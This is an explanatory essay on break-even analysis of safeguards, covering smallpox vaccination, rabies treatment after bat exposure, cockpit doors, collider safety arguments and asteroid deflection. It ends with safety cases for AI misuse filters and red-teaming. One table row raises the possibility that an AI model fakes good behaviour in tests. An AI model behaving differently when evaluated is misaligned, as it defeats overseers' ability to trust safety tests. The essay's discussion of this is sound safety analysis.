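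| Scenario | Deaths expected without advance vaccination | Deaths averted by vaccinating health workers | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release from a laboratory | 7 | at most 7 | none |
| Infected people spread the virus | 19 | at most 19 | none |
| Attack on a building | 300 | about 114 | 0.22 |
| Low-impact airport attack | 2,735 | roughly 620 to 1,040 | roughly 0.02 to 0.04 |
| High-impact airport attack | 54,729 | about 12,500 | 0.002 |

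In the two smallest scenarios, vaccination would kill more people than the outbreak, so it would do net harm even if the outbreak were certain. The figures for the low-impact airport attack assume that vaccination averts 23% to 38% of deaths, as in the other two attacks.

Each threshold is calculated as if only one kind of attack were possible. When several are possible, the expected benefits add up, so vaccination can be worthwhile even if no single attack reaches its threshold. With a 10% chance of a building attack and a 0.15% chance of a high-impact airport attack, vaccinating health workers would avert 0.10 × 114 + 0.0015 × 12,500 ≈ 30 deaths on average and cause 25.

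Vaccinating the public is a separate decision, and it would cause another 457 deaths. Once health workers are vaccinated, a high-impact airport attack would still kill about 42,000 people. Even if vaccinating the public saved them all, the probability of the attack would have to be above 457 / 42,000, or 1.1%, which is more than five times the threshold for health workers. Bozzette and colleagues favoured vaccinating health workers unless any attack was very unlikely, and the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely.

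The number of deaths averted comes from a model, and other models gave different results. Bozzette and colleagues found that vaccinating everyone in the attacked region after an attack would add little to isolation and contact tracing. Edward Kaplan of Yale University and his co-authors found the opposite. According to Science News' *Vaccine for All?*, their model predicted 110,000 deaths in a city that relied on the government's plan and 560 if the city quickly vaccinated everyone. If contact tracing works that badly, vaccinating people before an attack averts far more deaths, and the break-even probability falls accordingly.

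### The same calculation for one person

A health worker deciding whether to volunteer faces a different sum from the government's. Meltzer (2003), in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, calculated when the vaccine would lower one person's risk of serious illness. Rearranged as a threshold, his formula is

break-even probability of attack = (risk of serious side effects) / (chance of meeting the virus × chance of catching it × vaccine effectiveness)

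He put the risk of serious side effects at 1 in 100,000 and the vaccine's effectiveness at 98%. For a health worker with a 1% chance of contact with an infectious patient and a 70% chance of catching the disease from that contact, the break-even probability is about 1 in 700. For an investigator sent to look for cases, with a 40% chance of contact and a 40% chance of catching the disease from it, the break-even probability is about 1 in 16,000.

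For an ordinary member of the American public, the formula gives 2.9. A probability can't exceed 1, so the vaccine would raise this person's risk of serious illness even if the attack were certain. The result is this high because Meltzer assumed authorities would discover the attack after 1,000 cases and then respond effectively, and 1,000 cases among 280 million people is a smaller risk than 1 in 100,000.

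That result counts a case of smallpox as no worse than a serious side effect. Smallpox may kill 30% of unvaccinated patients, so Meltzer also tried counting one case as equal to 35 cases of side effects. With that weighting, a member of the public should accept the vaccine if the probability of attack is above about 8%. With the same weighting, if the attack infected 100,000 people before anyone noticed, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%. The public's threshold therefore depends heavily on how large an attack people have in mind and how much they fear the disease.

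### What the 2003 campaign found

The US government began vaccinating health and emergency workers in January 2003. CIDRAP News' *Study shows few serious problems among smallpox vaccinees* (2005) reports that officials had hoped to vaccinate as many as 500,000 people, but only 37,901 had received the vaccine by the end of October. Many of the workers approached had doubts about its risks and who would compensate them for an injury.

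*Adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States, January-October 2003* (Casey, Iskander and colleagues, 2005) describes 100 serious medical events after vaccination, including three deaths. The familiar complications were rare. One person had brain inflammation, and no patient needed the standard treatment for severe reactions to the vaccine virus. But 21 people had inflammation of the heart muscle or the sac around it, and ten had heart attacks or angina. No one had expected these heart problems from the historical data.

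Vaccinated soldiers had significantly more of the inflammation than unvaccinated ones, which is good evidence that the vaccine caused it. CIDRAP News' *Smallpox shot program called safe despite heart complications* reports about 78 cases per million soldiers vaccinated for the first time. The civilian count works out to about 550 per million, though the definition of a case and the age of the volunteers may explain part of the difference.

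The heart attacks are harder to interpret. Six volunteers had one, and two of them died. But more than three-quarters of the volunteers were between 40 and 64, an age at which some people have heart attacks anyway, and the rate did not appear higher than in similar unvaccinated people. Casey and colleagues did not conclude whether the vaccine caused the heart attacks.

The break-even probability depends heavily on whether the vaccine caused the two fatal heart attacks. If the 25 deaths Bozzette and colleagues expected would have occurred among about ten million workers, roughly the number the government hoped to reach in its second phase, the expected rate was 2.5 deaths per million people vaccinated, or about 0.1 among the 37,901. If the vaccine caused both deaths, the rate was at least 53 per million, and vaccinating ten million workers would kill more than 500 people. The break-even probability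 for a high-impact airport attack would then rise from 0.2% to about 4%, and vaccination could never be worthwhile against a building attack. If both deaths were coincidences, the original thresholds still apply.

Meltzer showed how much the inflammation matters to someone who counts illness instead of deaths. He raised the risk of serious side effects to 1 in 10,000, the rate of probable inflammation among civilian volunteers in the data he had. For a resident of a city of nine million that was certain to be the target of any attack, the break-even probability rises tenfold, from about 9% to 92%. (This counts heart inflammation, from which most patients recover, as equal to smallpox.)

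Once doctors knew about the heart problems, they could also reduce them. In March 2003 the CDC advised people at risk of heart disease to postpone vaccination, and none of the ten heart attacks and angina cases came after the warning. A break-even probability calculated before a campaign can therefore be too low if it omits a harm, or too high if people later learn how to avoid a harm it includes.

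### A bat in the bedroom

For rabies after contact with a bat, doctors can estimate the base rate, but the harm from the treatment is hard to measure. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms begin, but a course of vaccine and antibodies soon after exposure prevents it. The Canadian Immunization Guide's *Rabies vaccines* records no failures of this treatment in Canada or the United States. A bat's teeth are so fine that a sleeping person might not notice a bite, so from 1998 Canada recommended treatment for people who had slept in a room with a bat and could not rule out a bite, unless the bat tested negative.

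De Serres, Skowronski and colleagues (2009), in *Bats in the bedroom, bats in the belfry*, worked out how many people doctors would have to treat to prevent one case. They surveyed 14,453 households in Quebec and found that each year about one person in 1,000 slept in a room with a bat without knowing of any contact. Rabies from such encounters occurred once in 2.7 billion person-years in Canada and the United States. The number needed to treat is the share of people exposed each year divided by the yearly rate of rabies:

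0.00099 / (1 / 2.7 billion) = about 2.7 million

This estimate is based on only two cases between 1990 and 2007. In 15 other cases, the patient had no known direct contact with a bat, but some of these patients may have been bitten while asleep. If all 17 patients caught rabies in circumstances like these, the number needed to treat falls to 314,000.

Few safeguards allow such a direct estimate of the risk without them. In this case, De Serres and colleagues estimated that only 5% of eligible people received the recommended treatment, so the observed rate of rabies was almost the same as the rate without treatment.

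Since the treatment nearly always works and untreated rabies nearly always kills, the treatment saves one life per 314,000 to 2.7 million people treated. It does net harm if it kills more often than that. *Recommendations Regarding the Management of Bat Exposures to Prevent Human Rabies* (2009), from Canada's National Advisory Committee on Immunization (NACI), lists the known harms, including anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic reaction, in 1 in 10,000 people given one of the two vaccines. That would mean 31 to 267 such reactions for each rabies death prevented.

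While the manufacturer of the other vaccine distributed 1.1 million doses, American doctors and patients reported 24 serious events, not all of them necessarily caused by the vaccine. There were 20 reports of anaphylaxis, none fatal, although one person had the reaction while driving.

At five doses per person, 1.1 million doses are enough for about 220,000 people. By the rule of three, no fatal anaphylaxis among 220,000 people gives an upper bound on the risk of about 1 in 73,000. This is well above 1 in 314,000, so the safety record is too small to show that treating people after a night in a room with a bat prevents more deaths than it causes. Showing that would require between about 940,000 and 8 million treated people with no deaths from the treatment. The United States treats about 100,000 people a year for all kinds of exposure, according to CDC's *Clinical Screening for Rabies PEP*,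 so reaching that number would take between about nine and 80 years, assuming every death is reported.

The same treatment is easier to justify when a bat has touched someone. NACI gives a number needed to treat of 59,000 for direct contact without a known bite, so the treatment breaks even if it kills 1 in 59,000 people treated. A risk of death below 1 in 73,000 is therefore low enough.

In 2009 NACI stopped recommending treatment when there had been no direct contact. It argued that the risks of treatment matter relatively more when the benefit is very small. Another reason against the old policy was the staff time and money it required. Preventing one case would take 293 to about 2,500 health professionals working full-time for a year, plus 228 million to 2 billion Canadian dollars for vaccine, antibodies and tests. NACI's *Updated guidance on the assessment of exposure to a potentially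 rabid animal* (2026) keeps the 2009 rule for bats found in a room.

American guidance has been more cautious. In 2012, CDC guidance allowed doctors to consider treating someone who woke to find a bat in the room, while weighing treatment against the apparently low risk. Slides that CDC staff presented in 2021 still listed deep sleepers, unattended children and intoxicated people as cases for concern. The CDC's current page, updated in September 2026, calls for an immediate assessment after direct contact with a bat unless a bite or scratch can be ruled out, but does not mention bats merely found in a room. Some states' guidance does, such as Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Bats*, which says treatment "can be considered" for someone who wakes to find one there. A Maryland Department of Health training course supports this caution by noting that only 36% of the 70 Americans who caught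 rabies from bats between 1951 and 2024 had a known bite.

In NEJM's *Rabies Is Terrifying* (2026), the infectious disease doctor Paul Sax noted that Canada had dropped its recommendation "with no reported increase in rabies cases". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any increase would have been too small to detect. NACI expected such a case in Canada only once in 84 years, even if nobody were treated. On the more pessimistic assumption, there would be one about every ten years, or 1.7 in the 17 years since the change. Since only 5% of eligible people had been getting treatment, ending it would add less than 0.1 of a case over that time.

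In 2024, a child in Ontario died of rabies after a bat had been on his face, a situation in which Canadian guidance recommends treatment. The death at first looked like a counterexample because BBC's *Canadian child dies from rabies after bat found in bedroom* reported that the child had woken to a bat in the room and that the parents, seeing no bite or scratch, had not sought a vaccine. The contact with his face was described in the doctors' fuller account, covered in CFJC Today's *Doctors detail 2024 Ontario child rabies death* (2026). The doctors concluded that more people need to know about the guidance.

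### The locked cockpit door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that an intruder cannot force open. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller assessed these doors in *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008). They put the cost for American airlines at $40 million a year and assumed that the doors lower the risk of a repeat attack by a sixth. Their baseline was 300 deaths a year, the average if one attack killed 3,000 people every decade. The doors would then save 50 lives a year at $800,000 each, below the $1 million to $10 million per life that American regulators usually accept.

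The same figures give a break-even probability. At $10 million per life, the doors have to save four lives a year to justify their annual cost of $40 million. They save 500 lives (a sixth of 3,000) for each attack that would otherwise happen, so they break even if the yearly probability of an attack without them is 4 / 500, or 0.8%, which is one attack in 125 years. Air marshals cost $900 million a year and, in Stewart and Mueller's estimate, lower the risk by a sixtieth, so they would break even only if there were almost two attacks a year without them. Stewart and Mueller's *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013) reaches a similar result for marshals with a fuller break-even analysis.

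The calculation for the doors includes their cost in dollars but no deaths caused by them. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door behind him and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The captain had tried to break in, but the door held, as it was designed to. In November 2013, a captain at LAM Mozambique Airlines had locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing 33.

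These two crashes killed 183 people in about 23 years of flying with the new doors, or about eight a year worldwide. If American airlines make about a quarter of the world's flights and face the same risk, their share is two deaths a year. The doors then have to save six lives a year instead of four, and the break-even probability rises from 0.8% to 1.2%, or one attack in about 83 years. Two crashes are a poor basis for estimating a rate, so the long-run rate could be higher. At the top of the 95% interval, it is about 3.6 times the observed rate, which raises the break-even probability to 2.2%, or one attack in 45 years. Stewart and Mueller's assumed rate of one attack a decade is still well above that.

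Counting all 183 deaths against the doors probably overstates the harm they do. When a relief pilot put EgyptAir Flight 990 into a dive in 1999, the captain got back into the cockpit and still could not save the aircraft. American airlines also already required a second crew member to enter the cockpit when one pilot left before 2015, which may make their risk lower than elsewhere. A lock that someone outside could always override would have let the Germanwings captain in, but a hijacker could force a crew member to override it.

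The result depends most on the size of the attack. The doors do well in the calculation because each attack in it kills 3,000 people, most of them on the ground. Passengers on the fourth aircraft hijacked in 2001 fought back once they learned what had happened to the others, and passengers today would probably do the same. If a hijacking therefore killed only the 150 people aboard, the doors would save 25 lives per attack. With the cost and the two crashes included, the break-even probability would be 6 / 25, or 24% a year, which is about one hijacking of this kind every four years.

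### When the plausible range includes the threshold

Break-even analysis helps least when reasonable people disagree about whether the probability is above or below the threshold, as with the 0.2% threshold for a high-impact smallpox attack. There has been no smallpox attack in the 46 years since health authorities declared the disease eradicated, but by the rule of three this only puts the yearly probability below about 6.5%. The historical record can't settle the disagreement, because the threshold is far lower and applies to the whole period for which the vaccine protects people.

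Averaging expert opinions does not remove the difficulty. Suppose nine advisers put the probability at 0.05% and the tenth puts it at 2%. The average is 0.245%, just above the threshold, so a government that maximises expected lives saved would vaccinate because of one adviser. In a case like this, the decision still depends on an exact estimate, which the analysis was supposed to make unnecessary.

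Attackers, unlike bats, can also respond to the safeguard. If vaccinating health workers makes smallpox a less attractive weapon, vaccination prevents some attacks and limits the damage from others, so the threshold is too high. If the attackers switch to another weapon, some of the deaths counted as averted will happen anyway, so the threshold is too low.

Leaving a harm off the list is more dangerous, because the result doesn't show that anything is missing. Unlike a count of deaths, a break-even calculation includes only what the analyst enters. Pilots had deliberately crashed airliners before 2001, so an analyst could have asked how a cockpit door that keeps out hijackers might help such a pilot. The heart inflammation after smallpox vaccination would have been harder to predict.

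People who use the method reply that many decisions are not close. Vaccinating the whole public against a small smallpox attack does not break even at any probability of attack, and air marshals break even only if attacks on the scale of 2001 come almost twice a year. In such cases, people can decide without agreeing on the probability, which no argument could have settled. When the result is close, the analysis at least shows which number they need to argue about. For the cockpit doors, this was the number of people a hijacker could still kill.

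They can also work out how large an omitted harm would have to be to change the decision. If the chance of a high-impact smallpox attack is 1%, vaccinating health workers averts 125 deaths on average and causes 25, so an omitted harm would have to kill another 100 people to cancel the benefit. If the vaccine had caused the two fatal heart attacks of 2003, deaths at that rate would have exceeded this margin several times over. A better protection is to start with a small group and watch for unexpected harms, as the 2003 campaign did, partly because so few people volunteered.

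The method has the opposite weakness when the possible loss, L, is enormous. The break-even probability shrinks towards zero as L grows, so a safeguard against the end of civilisation, such as an asteroid deflection system, can pass at a probability far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the calculation.

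## Reasons to distrust the calculation

Sceptics think the chance of a mistake undermines most calculations about very rare events, not only those about the end of civilisation. They add that a calculation can leave out how a new safeguard affects the machines and people around it, or how an enemy might use it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The probability a reader needs is then

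P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the report's estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would hardly change the total.

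A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even experts who know that lives are at stake make such mistakes. In 1954, the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

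Doubt about the argument raises an estimate of one in a billion on average. A flaw could also mean that the true probability is lower than the report's, but an estimate that small can rise far more than it can fall.

### The test case of the Large Hadron Collider

When Ord and colleagues wrote, physicists were about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, and critics feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had answered with three arguments. Any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep its electric charge, and we would already know from the charged black holes made by cosmic rays whether it was dangerous. If it was both stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can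 still see. Their paper gave no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference.

Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the safety argument had to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

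The safety case for an earlier collider, RHIC in New York, contained a flaw of this kind. Part of the case was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find their planet intact however dangerous such collisions were, because they could not exist on a planet that had been destroyed.

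But Tegmark and Bostrom also repaired the argument, and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year. The flaw was real, yet correcting it gave no cause for alarm. This points to the weakest part of the case against the LHC. When a proof of safety fails, the probability of disaster goes back to whatever it was reasonable to believe without the proof, and that may be far below 0.15% for a black hole that eats planets. (The LHC has since run for years without disaster, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this proves little.)

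### Doubt on both sides of the comparison

Judging a safeguard requires two such estimates, one for the feared event and one for the harm the safeguard does. Suppose one analysis puts the base rate at 10⁻⁷ per exposure and another puts the rate of equally bad accidents caused by the safeguard at 10⁻⁹. If the safeguard always works, it seems to prevent a hundred accidents for each one it causes. Adding 10⁻⁶ to each figure to allow for flawed arguments, as in the first example, raises the rates to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, and the ratio falls from 100 to 1.1.

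The net benefit has hardly changed, because equal allowances for unknown mistakes cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. But the allowances have to be equal to within about 10%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unknown mistake that closely. If the allowance for the safeguard's harm is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ instead, the safeguard does net harm.

Errors are much more likely to cancel when the two estimates share the part that may be wrong. For example, the rate of severe fan damage dropped out of the comparison for the load reduction device, so a mistake in that rate would not change the result. The comparison between versions 7.0 and 7.1 of TCAS is also fairly reliable, because an error in the shared encounter model would have to favour one version very strongly to reverse a ratio of 30 to 1.

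Mistakes that affect only one estimate do not cancel out, and there is some reason to expect more of them in the estimate of the safeguard's harm. People usually design a safeguard after thinking hard about the danger it is meant to prevent. They have had less time to think about the safeguard itself, and may miss a harm like the heart inflammation after smallpox vaccination. Long use reduces this imbalance, because a safeguard that has been harmless in millions of exposures cannot be very dangerous under the conditions in which it was used.

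### Safety devices as extra parts

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex, and spread trouble between parts so quickly, that accidents are inevitable because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. A safety device may prevent the failure it was built for, but it also adds a part that can break, get in the way or mislead an operator. Ten parts can affect each other in 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Most of these pairs will never matter, but an engineer who models only the device's intended job will not examine any of them.

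The Fermi 1 nuclear reactor in Michigan, which used liquid sodium as a coolant, had an accident of this kind. *Overview of Past U.S. SFR Operations Experience* (Flanagan, 2019) traces it to 1956, when an official safety committee worried that if the core melted, the fuel might collect in a mass large enough to restart the chain reaction. In 1959 the builders therefore attached six zirconium plates beneath the core to split up any molten fuel that fell on them.

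Radiation alarms sounded on 5 October 1966 while the operators were raising the power. Fuel had melted in two of the core's fuel assemblies. Workers later saw a crumpled object below the core and removed it in March 1968. The plant's report for that April identifies it as one of the six plates, a sheet of metal about a millimetre thick (Costello, 1968, in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*). Flow tests "reasonably confirmed" that it could have blocked enough coolant to melt the fuel.

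After draining the sodium, workers found that a second plate had come loose. It was flatter than the first, and Costello (1969), in a later report under the same title, thought it was more likely to have caused the blockage. The plant's records leave little doubt that a safety plate was responsible, though it is somewhat uncertain which one.

Lochbaum (2013) adds in *Meltdown Proof* that engineers later judged a complete loss of coolant flow, the accident the plates were meant for, to be impossible. If they were right, its base rate was zero and the plates could only do harm.

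Fermi 1 is better evidence that safeguards can cause accidents than that such accidents are impossible to foresee. Someone could have asked what would happen if a plate came loose in a stream of sodium. There were also warnings that summer. The sodium leaving some assemblies was up to 47% hotter than the rest, and workers responded by moving assemblies around the core.

### Three ways that backups backfire

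In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) developed Perrow's theory after the attacks of September 2001, when American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan argued that redundancy, which means having more than one part or person able to do the same job, can reduce safety. The parts can share hidden faults, and people can shirk, or overcompensate by taking more risks.

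Sagan used aircraft engines to explain common faults, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumed for illustration that 40% of engine failures are this destructive. The table compares his assumption with a milder one of 1%, for aircraft that can fly on one engine and whose engines each fail on one flight in 10,000.

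| Engines | Crashes per million flights if 1% of failures are destructive | Crashes per million flights if 40% are destructive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 3 | 120 |
| 4 | 4 | 160 |

Under the milder assumption, adding a second engine makes flying fifty times safer, but adding a third makes it more dangerous than with two. Under Sagan's assumption, three engines are more dangerous than one. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777. The example shows that a calculation can include common faults if someone knows how often they occur. Experiments on programs written by separate teams, described in a later section, suggest that people often underestimate that frequency.

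People shirk because, unlike engines, they know they have a backup. Suppose a lone guard misses one intruder in 100. If a second guard joins and each relaxes enough to miss one in five, the pair will miss one in 25 even if their lapses are independent, which is four times as many as the lone guard missed.

Overcompensation means taking more risks because a safeguard seems to allow it. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Two rubber rings sealed the joint, and cold weather had stiffened both. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster, warned that the cold might stop the first ring from sealing in time. Four senior managers at the company had supported a delay, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring.

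The second ring thus gave the managers confidence but did not protect the crew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had another explanation for the launch decision. She thought that NASA had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal, and that the managers were following its rules.

### Replies to Scott Sagan

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the effect of hiring more guards depends on how well each guard works, and that extra guards can improve or worsen this. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, summarises this reply and several others. Yellman thought that Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone.

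Ghaffarzadegan then simulated a group of sites that has eight guards and needs ten. Managers keep hiring while they think security is too low. If hiring has no side effects, security rises to the target. If some recruits are working for terrorists, security improves at first but falls before reaching the target. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which lets in more infiltrators.

In the simulation, neither shirking nor overcompensation alone made hiring backfire. But shirking made the infiltration worse, and overcompensation left less protection to spare because managers who felt safe opened more risky sites. Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the results supported the arguments about common faults and shirking but not the one about overcompensation.

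This is modest support, because the simulation used no data from real guards. Its equations assume that the chance of infiltration rises twentyfold when there are a fifth more guards than managers can supervise. They also assume that 12 guards who shirk do the work of 8.4, and that it takes about 17 to do the work of ten. In a separate economic model, *Redundancy and Reliability*, shirking can make a larger team less reliable even without infiltrators. The simulation's most useful result may be that security did reach the target when managers increased supervision along with the number of guards.

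### Turning asteroids towards the Earth

A safeguard can also do harm by working as designed for the wrong person, as the locked cockpit door did for the Germanwings co-pilot. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), by the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, raised this objection to plans for deflecting asteroids. They argued that anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth may be able to push another asteroid onto one.

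By one estimate, an asteroid wider than about 1.5 kilometres hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, a 1-in-5,000 chance per century. Such an impact might kill 1.5 billion people, or 3,000 a year on average. When the estimate was made, smoking was killing about three million people a year.

One way to estimate the danger of misuse is to look for an asteroid that someone could divert towards the Earth. Nuclear explosions with a total yield of about 60 megatons could do this to an asteroid called 1991 OA when it passes in 2070. Among the roughly 100 large asteroids then known, only about one a century would come close enough to divert. But there were probably about 2,000 in all, and once astronomers had found nearly all of them, an attacker might have to wait only a few years for a suitable one.

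If an attack would be as deadly as a natural impact, a perfect deflection system adds as much risk as it removes when the chance of misuse is 1 in 500,000 a year. Sagan and Ostro did not know the chance of misuse but thought it was probably much higher than the risk of a natural impact. They pointed out that Hitler and Stalin had both ruled modern industrial states.

They advised looking for dangerous asteroids first and building a deflection system only after finding one. A $300 million telescope survey could find more than 95% of asteroids over a kilometre wide within 30 years, probably decades or centuries before any impact, so waiting would add almost no risk. The exception was comets from the outer solar system, which give only a few months' warning, but they thought a defence against these was beyond the world's means.

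*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB* (small solar system body) *Deflection*, from the charity Founders Pledge, argues that Sagan and Ostro exaggerated the danger. Hitting a target as small as the Earth is harder than making an asteroid miss it. Sagan and Ostro had accepted this, but did not think it was harder by orders of magnitude. The asteroid would also take months or longer to arrive, which would give others time to push it away. Anyone able to divert an asteroid could make a biological weapon more cheaply.

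These are good reasons for a government to prefer other weapons. They also suggest an advantage of building the system, since defenders would need one to push away an asteroid that someone had diverted toward Earth. But an argument about motives probably can't show that the chance of misuse is below 1 in 500,000 a year, because for a risk that small, the chance that the argument is wrong matters more than its conclusion.

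In September 2022 NASA tested asteroid deflection for the first time. Its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. An asteroid a kilometre wide has about 240 times the volume, so the test did not show that anyone can divert the objects Sagan and Ostro had in mind, either toward Earth or away from it.

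Astronomers have since found the vast majority of the largest dangerous asteroids, much as Sagan and Ostro advised, which weakens the case for a system against them. If astronomers have found 95% of them and none is on course to hit the Earth, the remaining risk is about a twentieth of the old figure, and the system does more good than harm only if the chance of misuse is below about 1 in 10 million a year. The case is stronger for smaller asteroids, because they hit more often and an attacker could do less damage with one. Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid about 200 metres wide hits every 10,000 years.

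### Deciding without a reliable number

Some sceptics still favour calculating. Ord and colleagues recommend having separate teams reach the answer by independent arguments, and having a "red" team look for danger while a "blue" team makes a neutral assessment. They also suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

Some approaches don't require a precise estimate. After Fermi 1, according to Flanagan, designers gave each fuel assembly several coolant inlets so that one loose object could no longer block them all. This lowers the base rate of blockages without adding a device that has to work in an emergency. Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait before building a deflection system has a similar advantage, because people can still build one later but can't easily erase the knowledge of how to do it once they have it.

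Modellers answer that waiting is also a choice, with its own risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risks from AI, argues that we have to use rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. If the FAA's review board had refused to estimate the risks of cockpit smoke and of the new takeoff procedure, pilots would have kept using the old one, just as if the board had judged the smoke to be the smaller risk.

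The sceptics' own advice rests on estimates too. Sagan and Ostro had to compare the chance of misuse with the chance of an impact. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be flawed, and work out what follows. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a reader should simply trust the report's 10⁻⁹, the probability of catastrophe is still

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or a hundred times the report's figure.

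They also deny that their argument would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two doubts cancel. A safeguard is harder to judge when people can describe how it could cause a disaster, as they can for asteroid deflection. Someone then has to decide how much to add to each estimate for possible mistakes, and the best guide is how often earlier estimates of very rare failures turned out to be wrong.

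## Safety cases for AI safeguards

It takes judgement to allow for possible mistakes, choose a prior and decide which harms to include in a break-even calculation. Supporters of safety cases therefore conclude that no single number can show whether a safeguard is worth having. They want the whole argument written down so that others can look for its weak steps. Nuclear, rail and aerospace companies have long done this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to do it too.

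*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is harder to make a safety case for AI than for a reactor. Engineers build an aircraft system to a specification, but AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. The model may also behave differently when users reword their requests. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not know when the model has changed. Developers therefore have to keep revising a safety case for as long as people use the system.

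### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case needs claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports each claim. Many engineers also record doubts, which are reasons a claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate.

A developer might claim that its filter blocks at least 98% of an AI assistant's answers that would help someone make a biological weapon, and offer as evidence that it blocked 995 out of 1,000 such answers in a test. The developer would argue that the test requests resemble those a dangerous user would send. One doubt is that amateurs may ask for things that the experts who wrote the test requests would not think of. The developer can collect requests from amateurs, narrow the claim, or record the doubt for whoever approves the system to weigh.

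To show that the filter does more good than harm, the developer also needs to argue that it rarely blocks answers people need, and to set out the evidence for that claim and the doubts about it separately.

### An example case against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend) cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters requests and answers, checks customers' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report weaknesses. It also hires a "red team" of testers who try to get dangerous answers despite these safeguards. The main claim is that, with the safeguards in place, the assistant adds less than a set amount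 of expected harm.

The table lists five of the supporting claims from Clymer and colleagues, the evidence they supply, and doubts that a reviewer might add.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices in one particular way | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities | A newer model might help skilled attackers, or do damage on its own |
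| The test requests are like those real users would send | Experts' assessment | Experts may not think like novices |
| The testers are more capable than novices | The developer hires skilled people, pays them for success and gives them no shares in the company | Thousands of novices may find something that a few experts miss |
| The model behaves in tests as it will in use | Research from 2024 suggesting that models could not fake good behaviour reliably | A model that could fake it would also pass the tests |
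| The developer will correct a dangerous rise in risk within a month | A written policy | Commercial pressure may delay the decision |

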